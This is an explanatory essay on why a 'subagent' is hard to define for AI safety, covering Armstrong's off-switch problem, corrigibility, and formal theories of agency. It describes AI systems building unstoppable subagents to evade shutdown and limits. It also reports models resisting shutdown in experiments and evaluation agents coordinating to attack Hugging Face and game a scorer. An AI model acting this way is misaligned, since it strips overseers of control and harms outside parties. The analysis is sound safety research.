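# The difficulty of defining a subagent

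## What a subagent is and why one might be forbidden

In writing on AI safety, a subagent is an agent that another agent creates, recruits or uses to pursue its ends. Subagents matter because many proposed safeguards bind one particular AI and may not cover a second system working towards the same end. *The subagent problem is really hard* (Stuart Armstrong, 2015) uses the off switch as its main case. Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought it trivial to install the switch and possible to give an AI motives that let people press it. But if the AI has already set up something else to finish the task, switching off the AI does little to stop the task.

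An AI can get round other restrictions in the same way. If it must reach a goal within a fixed number of computer cycles, it can use some of them to build a second system that has the same goal but no limit on cycles. A satisficer, an AI that settles for a "good enough" outcome, can reach one by building a maximiser, which seeks the best outcome it can get. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an Oracle as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. An Oracle can stay confined while it plans an unconfined copy of itself.

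### Agents, policies and utility functions

Provisionally, an agent is any system whose behaviour aims at some outcome. A man who wants a parcel to reach his sister by Friday is an agent. His policy is the rule that fixes what he does in each situation he can meet. For example, he goes to the post office if it is open, rings a courier if it has closed, and asks a neighbour if the courier has no room. His utility function gives every outcome a number, higher for the outcomes he prefers, such as 10 if the parcel arrives on Friday, 4 if it arrives on Saturday and 0 if it never arrives.

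With those numbers and some probabilities, he can compare his options. If the post has an 80% chance of delivering on Friday and otherwise delivers on Saturday, posting the parcel has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8. If a courier has a 95% chance of delivering on Friday and otherwise loses the parcel, hiring the courier has an expected utility of 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. A maximiser would pick the courier, while a satisficer with a threshold of 8 would accept either option. Once the courier has left, the delivery will go ahead even if the man falls ill, which is part of what he is paying for.

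The claim about satisficers is less obvious than the other two, and readers disputed it when Armstrong first made it, in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). He argued that a maximiser always takes the decision with the highest expected utility and a satisficer sometimes does not, so a maximiser serves the goal at least as well. For a system that can rewrite itself, becoming a maximiser may also be easier than working out a complicated plan. One commenter asked why a satisficer that could already meet its target would become one. Another gave an example in which a satisficer falls short of its target but a maximiser would reach it. Sally, a satisficer whose target is an expected 9 paperclips, enters a game that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8. If she wins, she can take 9, or refuse and get 10. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so her expectation before the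 toss is 8.5, which is below her target. A maximiser would refuse the 9 and get 10, so its expectation before the toss is 9. Sally can therefore meet her target by becoming a maximiser or, if she cannot alter her own code, by sending one in her place.

The example depends on what "satisficer" means. If an agent's utility stops rising at 9 paperclips, it gains nothing from the tenth and has no reason to change. Armstrong replied that such an agent is already a maximiser with a bounded utility function, and that the rest of the disagreement was about words. That seems right, but it leaves his claim weaker than the title suggests. Building a maximiser is often an acceptable option for a satisficer, but only sometimes a required one.

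### An agent that accepts its own off switch

Some months before Armstrong's post on subagents, he, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues analyzed a version of the off-switch problem mathematically in *Corrigibility* (2015). They looked for a utility function under which an agent shuts down when its programmers press a button, has no incentive to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise does its job. They also required that the agent build subagents and successors only if those obey shutdown commands too.

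Their model has three steps. The agent takes a first action, *a*. The programmers press the button or leave it alone. The agent sees which, and acts again. Let N be the utility function for the normal task and S one that rewards a proper shutdown. Under the proposal they tested, utility indifference, the agent's score is N if nobody presses the button and S + f(*a*) if somebody does, where

f(*a*) = E(N | no press, *a*) − E(S | press, *a*)

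and E stands for the expected value. The correction f pays the agent whatever it would have earned without the shutdown, and subtracts whatever it expects to earn from shutting down. Each first action then has the same expected score in both cases, and the agent will pay nothing to change the odds of a press.

Unfortunately it will also pay nothing to make anything else stoppable. Soares and colleagues imagine the agent starting a construction project, with heavy machinery that runs on software the agent writes. Suppose (the numbers are only for illustration) that making the machines obey the button costs a little time, worth one point of N, and that machines which ignore the button are a disaster by S:

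| Software for the machines | Expected N, no press | Expected S, press | Correction f | Score after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the button | 99 | 50 | 49 | 99 |
| Ignores the button | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |

The software that ignores the button scores one point higher whether or not anyone presses the button, because the correction grows enough to cancel the loss from the disaster. Soares and colleagues prove in general that the agent takes the gain, however small it is by N and however large the loss is by S. They add that Armstrong's own version of indifference avoids this failure but leaves the agent acting as if it held false beliefs, so it takes bad gambles.

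The agent in this example lets the programmers stop it, but its choices give no weight to whether they can also stop the machines. Ordering it to preserve shutdown above all else would not help much. As Soares and colleagues point out, it might then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down if asked.

Deliberate evasion is more alarming, but it requires more assumptions. Armstrong held that, whatever motivates an AI, creating subagents with the same motivation is almost always a good idea. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) disputes a parallel argument, that AIs will resist shutdown because survival serves nearly any goal. He replies that an agent may have several goals, and one of them, such as respect for human preferences, may count against survival. The agent therefore won't necessarily try to survive just because surviving would help with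 one goal. Thorstad discusses only an agent's own shutdown and sets aside the condition about new systems, but Armstrong's argument has the same gap. A subagent that would speed up the task may still be a bad idea for an agent that also values its owners' control.

Thorstad discusses an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 percent of the time. When they were instructed to comply, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Armstrong's easy half of the problem, getting an AI to let people press the switch, therefore looks achievable in some models but not yet secure in all. The experiment did not test the harder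 half, which is what a compliant model does about anything it has set running.

Thorstad's objection has much less force against the construction example. That example requires only that stoppable machines cost slightly more and that nothing in the agent's utility function offsets the extra cost. It doesn't assume that the AI schemes or values its own survival.

### Other uses of the word

Two other meanings of "subagent" are common enough to cause confusion. One is the component subagent, a part of an agent that may have goals of its own, which Demski and Garrabrant (2018) discuss in *Subsystem Alignment*. In their example, an agent for building houses should not start up a sub-agent that cares only about stairs. Demski and Garrabrant worry about parts that work against the whole agent's goals, whereas Armstrong's subagent is dangerous because it serves the goals of its parent agent, the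 AI that brought it about, without the parent's restrictions. The two kinds can be hard to tell apart. If the house-building agent runs its stairs program on a rented computer across town, the program is either a new part of the agent or a separate helper, depending on where one draws the agent's boundary.

Programmers who use AI coding tools give the word a more definite meaning. In Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic, a subagent is a separate instance of the model with its own context window (the text it has to work from). It does a task and returns only the result, according to Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026). Simon Willison, who documents his use of such tools on his blog, likens starting a subagent to any other tool call (a request the model makes to the software around it).

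Subagents in this sense are easy to forbid because the software defines what counts as one. The model starts them through a tool named Agent, and Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* states that a model cannot start any if that tool is left off its list. Where Anthropic allows subagents to start their own subagents, the software withholds the tool at the fifth level down, so subagents at that level cannot start any.

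It is also narrow. A model without the Agent tool may still have permission to run ordinary commands, and it might use them to write a script that continues the work or to launch an independent session. Anthropic's documentation lists independent sessions under a different name. For Armstrong's purposes the name makes no difference, because a new session that pursues the task without the first one's limits is what the restriction was meant to prevent.

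### Two questions and a list of hard cases

A definition in Armstrong's sense has to settle both what makes something an agent and what makes it subordinate to another agent. Something can easily meet one condition without the other. The van that carries the parcel completely serves the man's purpose, but few people would call it an agent. A courier working for somebody else is an agent but doesn't serve the man at all. The courier the man did hire serves him for an afternoon, for a fee, along with forty other customers, and probably wouldn't think of himself as anybody's subagent.

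Armstrong thought a subagent "almost impossible" to define, and he argued this mostly by asking whether particular things would count. His candidates included a corporation, an employee, a human being whom the AI has seduced, and a thousand pieces of code on different computers that occasionally exchange a message. Another was a pile of rocks with water running through it, which could be conceptual art or a slow computer. The last was a meme (a unit of culture that spreads by copying) so virulent that it turns all of humanity into *its* subagents.

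These cases are hard for different reasons. The employee and the seduced human are clearly agents, but it is unclear whether they are the AI's agents. With the rocks and the scattered code, it is unclear whether there is an agent at all, or how many there are. A corporation and the meme raise both doubts. An AI that released a meme might also find it hard to tell which of them was working for the other.

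### What the definition is for

In conversation, people can talk loosely about firms wanting things and employees acting for them, because they can explain what they mean when a case is odd. A direct restriction, meaning a rule that forbids or limits subagents as such, has to classify every plan the AI might consider, including plans that nobody thought of when writing the rule. The milder condition from Soares and colleagues, that an agent may build only stoppable subagents, requires the same classification, because the agent still has to know which of the things it sets going must stop when the button is pressed. Armstrong tried to define a subagent by how a thing reacts to changes around it, but he was not satisfied with the definition, and he put more hope in limiting an AI's influence on the world than in identifying its subagents.

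The standard is high because a capable system searches for plans that score well under its utility function. If a rule blocks the usual way to a result the function favours, any plan that reaches the result and falls outside the rule's wording will still score well, whether or not the system has anything like an intention to cheat. Much cruder searches already find such plans. Soares and colleagues recall an experiment that Bird and Layzell published in 2002, in which a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by repeated variation and selection, had to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. One of the designs it produced used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio to pick up signals from nearby personal computers, instead of generating its own. Any engineer could have seen that this was not an oscillator, but the algorithm scored designs only against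 the specification.

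## Parts and boundaries, and the case of distributed code

The most familiar way to define an agent is by its parts. An agent has a boundary, sensors that bring in information from outside it, actuators that act on what is outside it, and a goal that links sensing to action. In a robot vacuum cleaner, the casing is the boundary, the bumper and camera are the sensors, the wheels and brush are the actuators, and the goal is a clean floor.

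The 1995 edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook defined an agent without mentioning goals, as anything that "can be viewed as" sensing its environment and acting on it. A mousetrap fits this definition, and requiring a goal would not obviously exclude it, since a mousetrap's purpose is to catch mice. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) quotes this definition and several others, and objects that they rely on words like "sensing", "action" and "goal", which need defining as much as "agent" does. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) says newer definitions have not helped much. Most of them add only that an agent can break a complex task into steps and carry them out with little supervision.

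### What makes a bacterium an agent

Barandiaran and colleagues propose three conditions for agency. The first is individuality, which requires a system to distinguish itself from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because somebody uses them as one. If agents also depended on an observer to define their boundaries, every agent would need another agent to define it, and that agent would need another in turn.

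An agent must also be the source of what it does. For Barandiaran and colleagues, this means that the system changes some of the conditions that govern its interaction with its environment. The state of the system, S, and the state of the environment, E, constantly affect each other, and this relation is symmetrical. The asymmetry comes from a further equation, Δp = H(S), which holds only for a limited time and describes how the system's state changes some of those conditions, p. For example, a person diving off a cliff uses their muscles to move from solid ground into free fall, and gravity then pulls them down. Energy use is a poor guide to whether a system is the source of its actions, because a gliding bird spends almost no energy and still steers. Statistics are little better, because a person who dives off a cliff and a person who falls off it move in nearly the same way. Barandiaran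 and colleagues admit that their account is still incomplete.

The last condition is a norm, a standard by which the system itself can succeed or fail. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from that person, but they are not actions because they cannot succeed or fail by such a standard. A kitten warmed by its mother has a norm, its body temperature, but it does not meet all the conditions because the mother does the warming. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three.

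Their full definition explains where the boundary and the norm come from. An agent is a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, so that any of them would run down if cut off from the rest. It must also be adaptive, meaning it adjusts its interactions with the environment in ways that help keep some of those processes going. A bacterium builds and repairs its own membrane, and some conditions are good or bad for it whether or not anyone is watching. Tomczyk notes in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that the definition doesn't require life, and applies it to groups and to people combined with machines.

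Under this definition, the vacuum cleaner no longer counts as an agent, because its makers decided where it ends and what counts as a clean floor, and it does nothing to keep its own parts in existence. That may be the right result for a biologist, but it is awkward for anyone trying to restrict subagents. An AI could write a program that skillfully pursued the AI's goal but did nothing to maintain itself. The program would not be an agent, because its only goal came from its maker, so a rule based on this definition would exempt the obedient helpers that worried Armstrong.

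### A thousand programs

Armstrong describes the case of the thousand scattered pieces of code in a single sentence of *The subagent problem is really hard*. The following example adds detail. Suppose an AI must keep a collection of weather records online. It rents a thousand computers and puts a program on each. Every program holds a copy of the records and replaces any other copy that disappears. The programs run the same code, share one log of missing copies, have the same goal and exchange messages every hour. The owners then switch off the AI, and the records stay online.

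Most people would probably call this one system. It is less clear which of the shared features makes it one.

The code doesn't seem to determine which programs belong to the agent. If somebody rewrote half of them in another language, the records would be just as safe, and nobody would say that one agent had become two. A library elsewhere could also run the same code to protect its own collection without becoming part of the AI's scheme.

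Now suppose there is no shared log, and each program keeps its own notes and passes news to its neighbours. If the parts of an agent must share a memory by definition, there are now a thousand agents instead of one, even though the records are as well maintained as before. Sharing a memory doesn't guarantee unity either. Buyers and sellers on a stock exchange all add to the same order book, but they want opposite things.

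A shared goal isn't enough to make several programs one agent, though it looks like a more promising test because the goal is the reason to worry about the programs at all. Two strangers who both want a river cleaned up are still two agents. Goals can also differ without any outward sign. Suppose each of the thousand programs aimed to preserve only its own copy, and restored its neighbours' copies because they would then restore its own. Counting by goals would give a thousand agents, but they might behave exactly as they would if they shared one goal.

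Communication is a matter of degree, so somebody would have to choose a threshold. If the messages drop from hourly to weekly to yearly, there is no obvious point at which one agent turns into a thousand. The programs might even coordinate without messages, with each checking the public web for missing copies and following a rule that settles in advance which of them acts. Rival trading programs, by contrast, may react to each other thousands of times a second.

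The network criterion from Barandiaran and colleagues uses none of the four features and depends instead on what keeps each process going. Suppose that a program that crashes stays down until another program restarts it. Each program then depends on others and keeps others going, and would sooner or later stop for good if cut off from the rest. The thousand programs form one individual, even if they exchange a single message a year. But if the hosting companies restart crashed programs as part of their service, the programs no longer need each other and are a mere collection. A single program wouldn't qualify as an individual either, since it does nothing to keep itself running, so there would be no individuals at all.

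The criterion can also include too much. If the programs pay their own rent and a small hosting firm depends on that income to survive, each keeps the other going. Taken literally, the criterion then makes the firm part of the individual. Barandiaran and colleagues allow autonomous systems to overlap, which makes this result less absurd but doesn't make individuals any easier to count.

A more mathematical approach has similar problems. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, looked for agents in simple simulated worlds, made of variables that change step by step under fixed probabilities. He found no accepted formal way to pick out the things in such a world, let alone the agents, so he proposed that a pattern is an entity if every part of it makes every other part more probable. The reasoning is that half a living organism is much rarer than a whole one. Biehl points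 out that soap bubbles also qualify, so an entity is not necessarily an agent, and his thesis does not define the pursuit of goals. He worked out the entities only for worlds of two variables, because the calculation is infeasible for large worlds without heavy approximation. The thousand programs would probably count as an entity even if they never interacted, because an AI that has installed one of them has probably installed the rest.

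### Whether agency depends on the observer

These counts may conflict because there is no single correct count. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that any measurement of a system's agency is relative to a reference frame, a set of choices made before measuring. It adopts the conditions from *Defining Agency*, treats adaptivity as a fourth, and argues that each of the four depends on such a choice.

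To illustrate individuality, they use the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. While the person feels the way ahead with the stick, it works as a sensor, and the boundary could include both. When the person stops to examine the stick, it is better to leave it outside. Nan Jiang gave a second example, from inside a learning system. A neural network processes what the system observes, and a learning algorithm uses the result to choose actions. An engineer can draw the boundary around the whole network, including the random number generator, or around only its last few layers. With the narrower boundary, the earlier layers belong to the environment, and the agent receives their output instead of the raw observations. If those layers produce the same output for two situations, the smaller agent has to treat them alike, while the larger one could learn to tell them apart.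 Jiang proved that the choice of boundary can change important quantities and which policy is best.

Abel and colleagues argue that identifying the source of an action also depends on a choice, even when it seems natural to say that a bird flaps its wings or that a wrecking ball, not the wall, is responsible when the wall falls. Zachary Kenton and colleagues, who developed a causal test for agents, say that its result depends on which variables the modeller includes. Identifying goals requires a choice too, because almost any behaviour fits some goal, and an observer needs a further principle to separate meaningful goals from trivial ones. A policy that gives different outputs for different inputs looks adaptive if any change of output counts as adaptation, but fixed if only a change in the policy itself counts.

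Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical, and they neither define a reference frame mathematically nor formally prove that agency depends on one. They also call these choices "arbitrary", which is stronger than their argument supports. Several boundaries may be plausible in general while the purpose at hand picks out one of them, as it does with the stick. They borrow the conditions from Barandiaran and colleagues but don't discuss the self-maintaining network, which was supposed to settle the boundary without an observer. An observer who drew a bacterium's boundary somewhere other than its membrane would be missing something about how the bacterium works.

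Software has no membrane, so the case for frame dependence is much stronger for the thousand programs than for the bacterium. Frame dependence would not by itself make a rule impossible. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, and speed limits work because everyone measures against the road. People could similarly agree on a frame for deciding what counts as an agent. But a driver cannot change a car's speed by rearranging its parts, whereas an AI that builds a subagent decides where the subagent's parts run, what they share and what keeps them going. It could therefore choose an arrangement that does not count as an agent under the agreed frame.

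### Measuring how a system handles information

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) reject frame-dependence in a footnote to *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, because it would make agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. Abel and colleagues could accept most of this, since they set out to show something close to it. The objection should persuade only someone who already thinks agency must be objective.

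More useful is the alternative that Kagan and colleagues propose, which sorts systems by how they process information. A system in Class I reacts to its present input and has no memory. One in Class II has a memory but always transforms its input by the same rule. One in Class III alters the rule itself in response to its own past outputs:

Rₜ = Tₜ(Iₜ) + εₜ

Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ)

Here, I is the input, R the output, ε random noise, and T the rule that turns input into output. After each step, G produces a new rule from the old rule and the latest output. Kagan and colleagues claim that every agent must be in Class III, but not that everything in Class III is an agent.

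They illustrated the classes by feeding a regular wave into three simulated devices and plotting output against input. A thermostat-like switch had only two output levels. A memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltage previously applied to it, traced the same loop repeatedly, which is a sign of memory. A memristor that also adjusted its own sensitivity traced a loop that gradually drifted, which they read as a sign of adaptation.

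The drift can be measured without ascribing a goal to the device. The classes, however, are less objective than the plots. The equations for the self-adjusting memristor are as fixed as those for the ordinary one, but they contain extra variables. The device falls in Class III because Kagan and colleagues count those variables as part of the rule instead of the memory. Abel and colleagues described almost the same choice under adaptivity. Such choices shift easily. For example, Kagan and colleagues list the on/off thermostat under Class I and the "bang-bang" thermostat, which also switches on and off, under Class II.

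The hierarchy also doesn't help with counting agents, because someone has to decide what belongs to a system, and what its inputs and outputs are, before sorting it into a class. Kagan and colleagues acknowledge that boundaries are fuzzy when one information-processing system sits inside another. Each of the thousand programs might follow a fixed rule while the network as a whole changed its behavior based on what had worked. Miehling and colleagues argue in a position paper that a system of fairly simple agents can have a collective agency beyond that of its members. If so, the thousand programs could together be one agent even if none of them is an agent on its own.

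### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

The counting problem became less hypothetical in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent investigators to OpenAI for six days. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched all the agents itself, so none had a parent agent. The case therefore bears on how to count agents, not on what makes one subordinate.

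METR counted one agent each time OpenAI started a model on a task, and each agent had its own record of actions and reasoning. Counting by underlying code would give far fewer agents, because the evaluation used only a few models and mainly involved one internal model. Many agents had exactly the same task as another, and some of these formed teams with what they called their "exact duplicates". But they did not treat themselves as a single agent. When one of them came across an earlier agent with the same task, it chose a name to distinguish the two.

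The evidence about goals is mixed. Every agent had its own task to pass, but many also looked for a general way to get a passing score from the automated scorer, and the attack grew out of that work. Some ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances, to get information for what they called the "collective". A part of a larger agent might do that, but so might a loyal member of a team. But recruiters sometimes had to pressure other agents heavily to take part, and attempts to coordinate sometimes ended in conflict.

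No single agent directed the rest. METR estimated that the most prominent early coordinator sent roughly a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. Of 30 agents METR sampled at random, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to that coordinator.

Counting by runs gives about 1,200 agents, counting by models gives a few, and counting by joint effort gives perhaps one. METR's choice to count runs suits an investigation that has to read the records one run at a time. Someone who wanted to stop the attack would instead have needed to know how many runs had to end before the rest stopped. The report has only limited evidence on this. Early on 12 July many runs, including those of all the central coordinators METR had identified, ended at once for reasons METR does not know. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, but METR thinks this was partly because the attack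 had produced little of use for fooling the scorer.

### Which AI did it

Courts may have to decide what counts as one agent before philosophers do. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household in 2030 that lets an AI assistant speed up its internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out small, cheap models to look around. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. By then the small models no longer exist, and nobody can say which AI approved the arrangement. Arbel and colleagues ask whether the assistant and its copies are one agent or eighteen, and whether the small models are agents at all or only appendages of the others.

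They separate two kinds of identity that might matter to the law. Thin identity ties each act of an AI to a human who can be held accountable for it, much as banking rules tie each payment to a known customer. Thick identity sorts the AIs themselves into discrete, persistent units with stable and coherent goals. In the Hugging Face case, thin identity is fairly simple to establish, since all the agents came from OpenAI's evaluation. METR's figures don't settle how to divide those agents into units of the thick kind.

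Arbel and colleagues think that the law will need thick identity because owners cannot foresee or monitor everything their AIs do. They compare punishing only owners to a legal system that could punish Wal-Mart for an employee's murderous rampage but could not punish the employee. A penalty deters an AI only if it frustrates that AI's goals, so a court has to know where the AI that did the harm stops and another begins. None of the obvious units works, because a single conversation with a model can move between chips in different countries, and copies of one model may share a goal or work against each other.

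Even thin identity would help restrict subagents. If the owners of the weather-record AI had to answer for everything it started, they would have a reason to find all of the programs, whether these made up one agent or a thousand. They would also have a reason to hide their connection to the programs. Arbel and colleagues expect such hiding to be common, since starting another copy of a model is vastly easier than stealing a person's identity.

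For thick identity, Arbel and colleagues propose that the law create the units instead of trying to discover them. Humans would own an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, and AIs would run it. It could hold property, make contracts and face lawsuits, and the law would treat an act as the A-corp's only if it carried the A-corp's digital certificate. Since almost any goal takes money and computing power, the AIs in charge would have good reason to share control only with AIs that had the same goals. A-corps that chose badly would waste their resources and disappear. Arbel and colleagues predict that each survivor would behave like a single agent.

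The prediction rests on economic reasoning, and nobody has tried the idea. It also applies only to AIs that need something from the legal system. A thousand programs could go on restoring weather records without a certificate if somebody had paid their rent in advance. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption would not be enough, and suggest making A-corps a condition of access to American markets and computing power. Even within the scheme, the AIs in charge would have to audit other AIs and test their behavior to find out which ones shared their goals.

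## Goals that explain behaviour, and the case of computing rocks

An auditor can look for an AI's goals by watching what it does, without examining how its parts fit together. The philosopher Daniel Dennett based an account of agency on this kind of judgement. Someone who takes what he called the intentional stance predicts a system's behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it and assuming that it acts rationally on them. The same behaviour can also be predicted from the system's material and the laws of physics, which Dennett called taking the physical stance. He held that ascribing beliefs and desires is justified when it helps to predict what the system does.

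Defining an agent as something whose behaviour is easiest to predict from a goal avoids most of the search for parts. An observer of the thousand programs that keep weather records online need not decide whether they share a memory or how often they exchange messages. If assuming that the group is trying to keep the records online lets the observer predict that a deleted copy will be back by evening, and no account of the code makes this as easy to predict, the programs together behave as an agent. Each program might pass the same test alone, which would not conflict with the group passing it. The approach also covers the obedient helper that does nothing to maintain itself, which the definition from Barandiaran and colleagues left out.

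*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws directly predict the parabola a falling stone follows, but saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain that path. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. For the third example, a game-playing computer, the paper uses the part of the Go program AlphaGo that picks a move directly from the board position, without searching ahead. A mechanical description would be a vast list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a good deal.

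### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turn the two stances into rival hypotheses about a system's behaviour. A device is a rule that gives the probability of each output, given the inputs and outputs so far. An agent is a utility function. To predict the outputs, the observer calculates which actions are best for that function and assumes that the system usually, but not always, takes one of them.

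Many rules and many utility functions are possible, so each hypothesis is a weighted average:

M_d = Σ w_d × (probability of the behaviour under rule d)

M_g = Σ w_u × (probability of the behaviour under utility function u)

The weights w are prior probabilities, which the observer chooses beforehand. If agents and devices are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_d + M_g)

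Orseau and colleagues call this a subjective probability. Every physical system has a description of each kind, and the formula measures how much sense it makes for a particular observer to use one of them. That fits Abel and colleagues' claim that agency depends on a frame of reference.

To test the method, they steered a triangle around a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent hypothesis allowed four goals, one for each balloon. The device hypothesis allowed the triangle to react only to its last move and to whatever was directly ahead, which still left about 10¹⁴ possible rules. Each number below is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a hypothesis gave to the triangle's path. A lower number means a better fit, and a difference of 1 is a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

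| Path | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Following the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Heading for one balloon, then for another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device (probability 0.92) |

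Most of this agrees with common sense. The slow route to the blue balloon still counts as an agent's behaviour, because the balloon was so hard to get to that a simple rule would rarely have reached it. For the triangle that followed the walls, a rule to turn when there is a wall ahead predicts the path much better than any of the four goals, though somebody watching might say that the triangle wanted to avoid the walls.

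The path towards two balloons is more troubling. The agent hypothesis won there only because Orseau and colleagues used a version in which goals can change along the way. With a fixed goal, the agent hypothesis scored 92.14, and the device hypothesis would have won easily.

Orseau and colleagues also assume a clearly identified system with known inputs and outputs. An observer could apply the formula to one of the thousand weather programs, to half of them or to all of them, and would get an answer each time, but the formula doesn't determine which group to test.

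### A walk along the edge of a grid

A small example, not from the paper, helps show how much depends on the descriptions the observer allows. An object starts in a corner of an empty 7 by 7 grid and moves six squares along the edge to the next corner. Under the agent hypothesis, the object is heading for a goal square, which is equally likely to be any of the 49. It takes a shortest path, and when two moves are equally good, it picks each with equal probability.

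If its goal was the corner it reached, it had no other shortest path, so its walk had a probability of 1. If its goal was one of the other six squares on the far side, it had two equally good moves at every step, and the probability of walking straight along the edge was (1/2)⁶, or 1/64. No other goal allows the walk at all. The agent hypothesis as a whole therefore gives it a probability of

(1 + 6/64) / 49 ≈ 0.0223

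Suppose the only alternative is that the object is a device that moves in one of the four directions at random at each step. Such a device would produce the walk with probability (1/4)⁶, or about 0.00024. With equal priors, the probability that the object is an agent is 0.0223 / (0.0223 + 0.00024), or about 0.99.

Suppose we replace the random device with four equally likely devices, each of which always moves in its own fixed direction. One of them would produce exactly the observed walk, so the walk has a probability of 1/4 under the device hypothesis. The probability that the object is an agent drops to 0.0223 / (0.0223 + 0.25), or about 0.08, even though its behaviour is the same.

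The probability of an agent also depends on which goals are listed. If only the four corners could be goals, the walk would have a probability of (1 + 1/64) / 4, or about 0.254, under the agent hypothesis. The probability of an agent, against the same four devices, would be about 0.50. In a warehouse full of trolleys that roll in straight lines, 0.08 is probably the most sensible of these answers, but that judgement relies on what people know about warehouses.

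One way to avoid choosing the rival hypotheses by hand is to admit every rule that a computer could follow and give shorter rules more weight. Orseau and colleagues consider this but point out that some of those rules contain a planner and a goal, so a "device" can imitate any agent with only a fixed penalty for the length of the planner's code. The agent hypothesis can then never outscore the device hypothesis by more than that penalty, however long the observer watches.

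Penalising devices for computing time as well increases the penalty for imitating an agent. But the scheme doesn't penalise agents for the time they spend planning, so everything may now look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating with an extra penalty for agents, such as counting the length of each utility function twice. That may be reasonable, but it is another choice someone has to make.

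### Goals that fit everything

All the goals in these tests had the form "get to this square". Without some such restriction, we can find a goal that explains any behaviour. In a 2000 paper on inferring goals from behaviour, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell noted that every policy is optimal under a utility function that gives every outcome the same number. With this utility function, even a stone lying in a field counts as perfectly rational.

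A constant utility function poses little problem for Orseau and colleagues. In their scheme, an agent chooses between equally good actions with equal probability. An agent that values all outcomes equally therefore acts at random, and treating a system as such an agent predicts its behaviour no better than treating it as a random device. Goals tailored to fit the observed behaviour are harder to dismiss.

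In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove that every system has at least a trivial description in terms of goals and beliefs. If the system is deterministic, there is even a description under which its actual behaviour is the only optimal behaviour. The observer need only suppose that the system believes it must do exactly what it does, and that any departure would permanently ruin its chances of success. They present this as a challenge for methods like that of Orseau and colleagues, because it means that agents as a class have no distinctive behaviour for a test to detect.

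McGregor and colleagues suspect that such a description will rarely, if ever, be a useful way to explain a real agent. They also accept that their framework cannot yet separate good descriptions from bad ones. Simplicity is the obvious criterion to try, since a goal constructed to fit a long and complicated behaviour should itself be long and complicated.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that simplicity is not enough either, at least when the observer doesn't know how rational the system is. They split a person into a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all of the person's mistakes. The observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R). For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward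 function.

When the man goes to the post office or rings the courier, the natural reading is that he wants his parcel to reach his sister by Friday and is fairly good at arranging this. But he might want nothing, and have a planner that produces these actions whatever he wants. He might want each of his movements for its own sake. He might even want the parcel never to arrive, and have a planner that always does the opposite of what would serve him. All these readings predict the same actions.

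Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a description by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Once a program contains the man's policy, a few more lines turn it into the reading on which he wants nothing, or the one on which he wants each movement he makes, so these two are among the shortest readings. The reading on which he hates the parcel arriving is about as short as the natural one, because it only adds one minus sign to the wants and another to the planner.

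The natural reading is probably longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to record exactly how a person falls short of rationality, such as why an irrelevant number seems to shift what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer only informal support for this conjecture. Their other results hold only for "reasonable" programming languages, since somebody could design a language in which the natural reading was the shortest. They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which they call normative assumptions, and cannot get these by watching behaviour.

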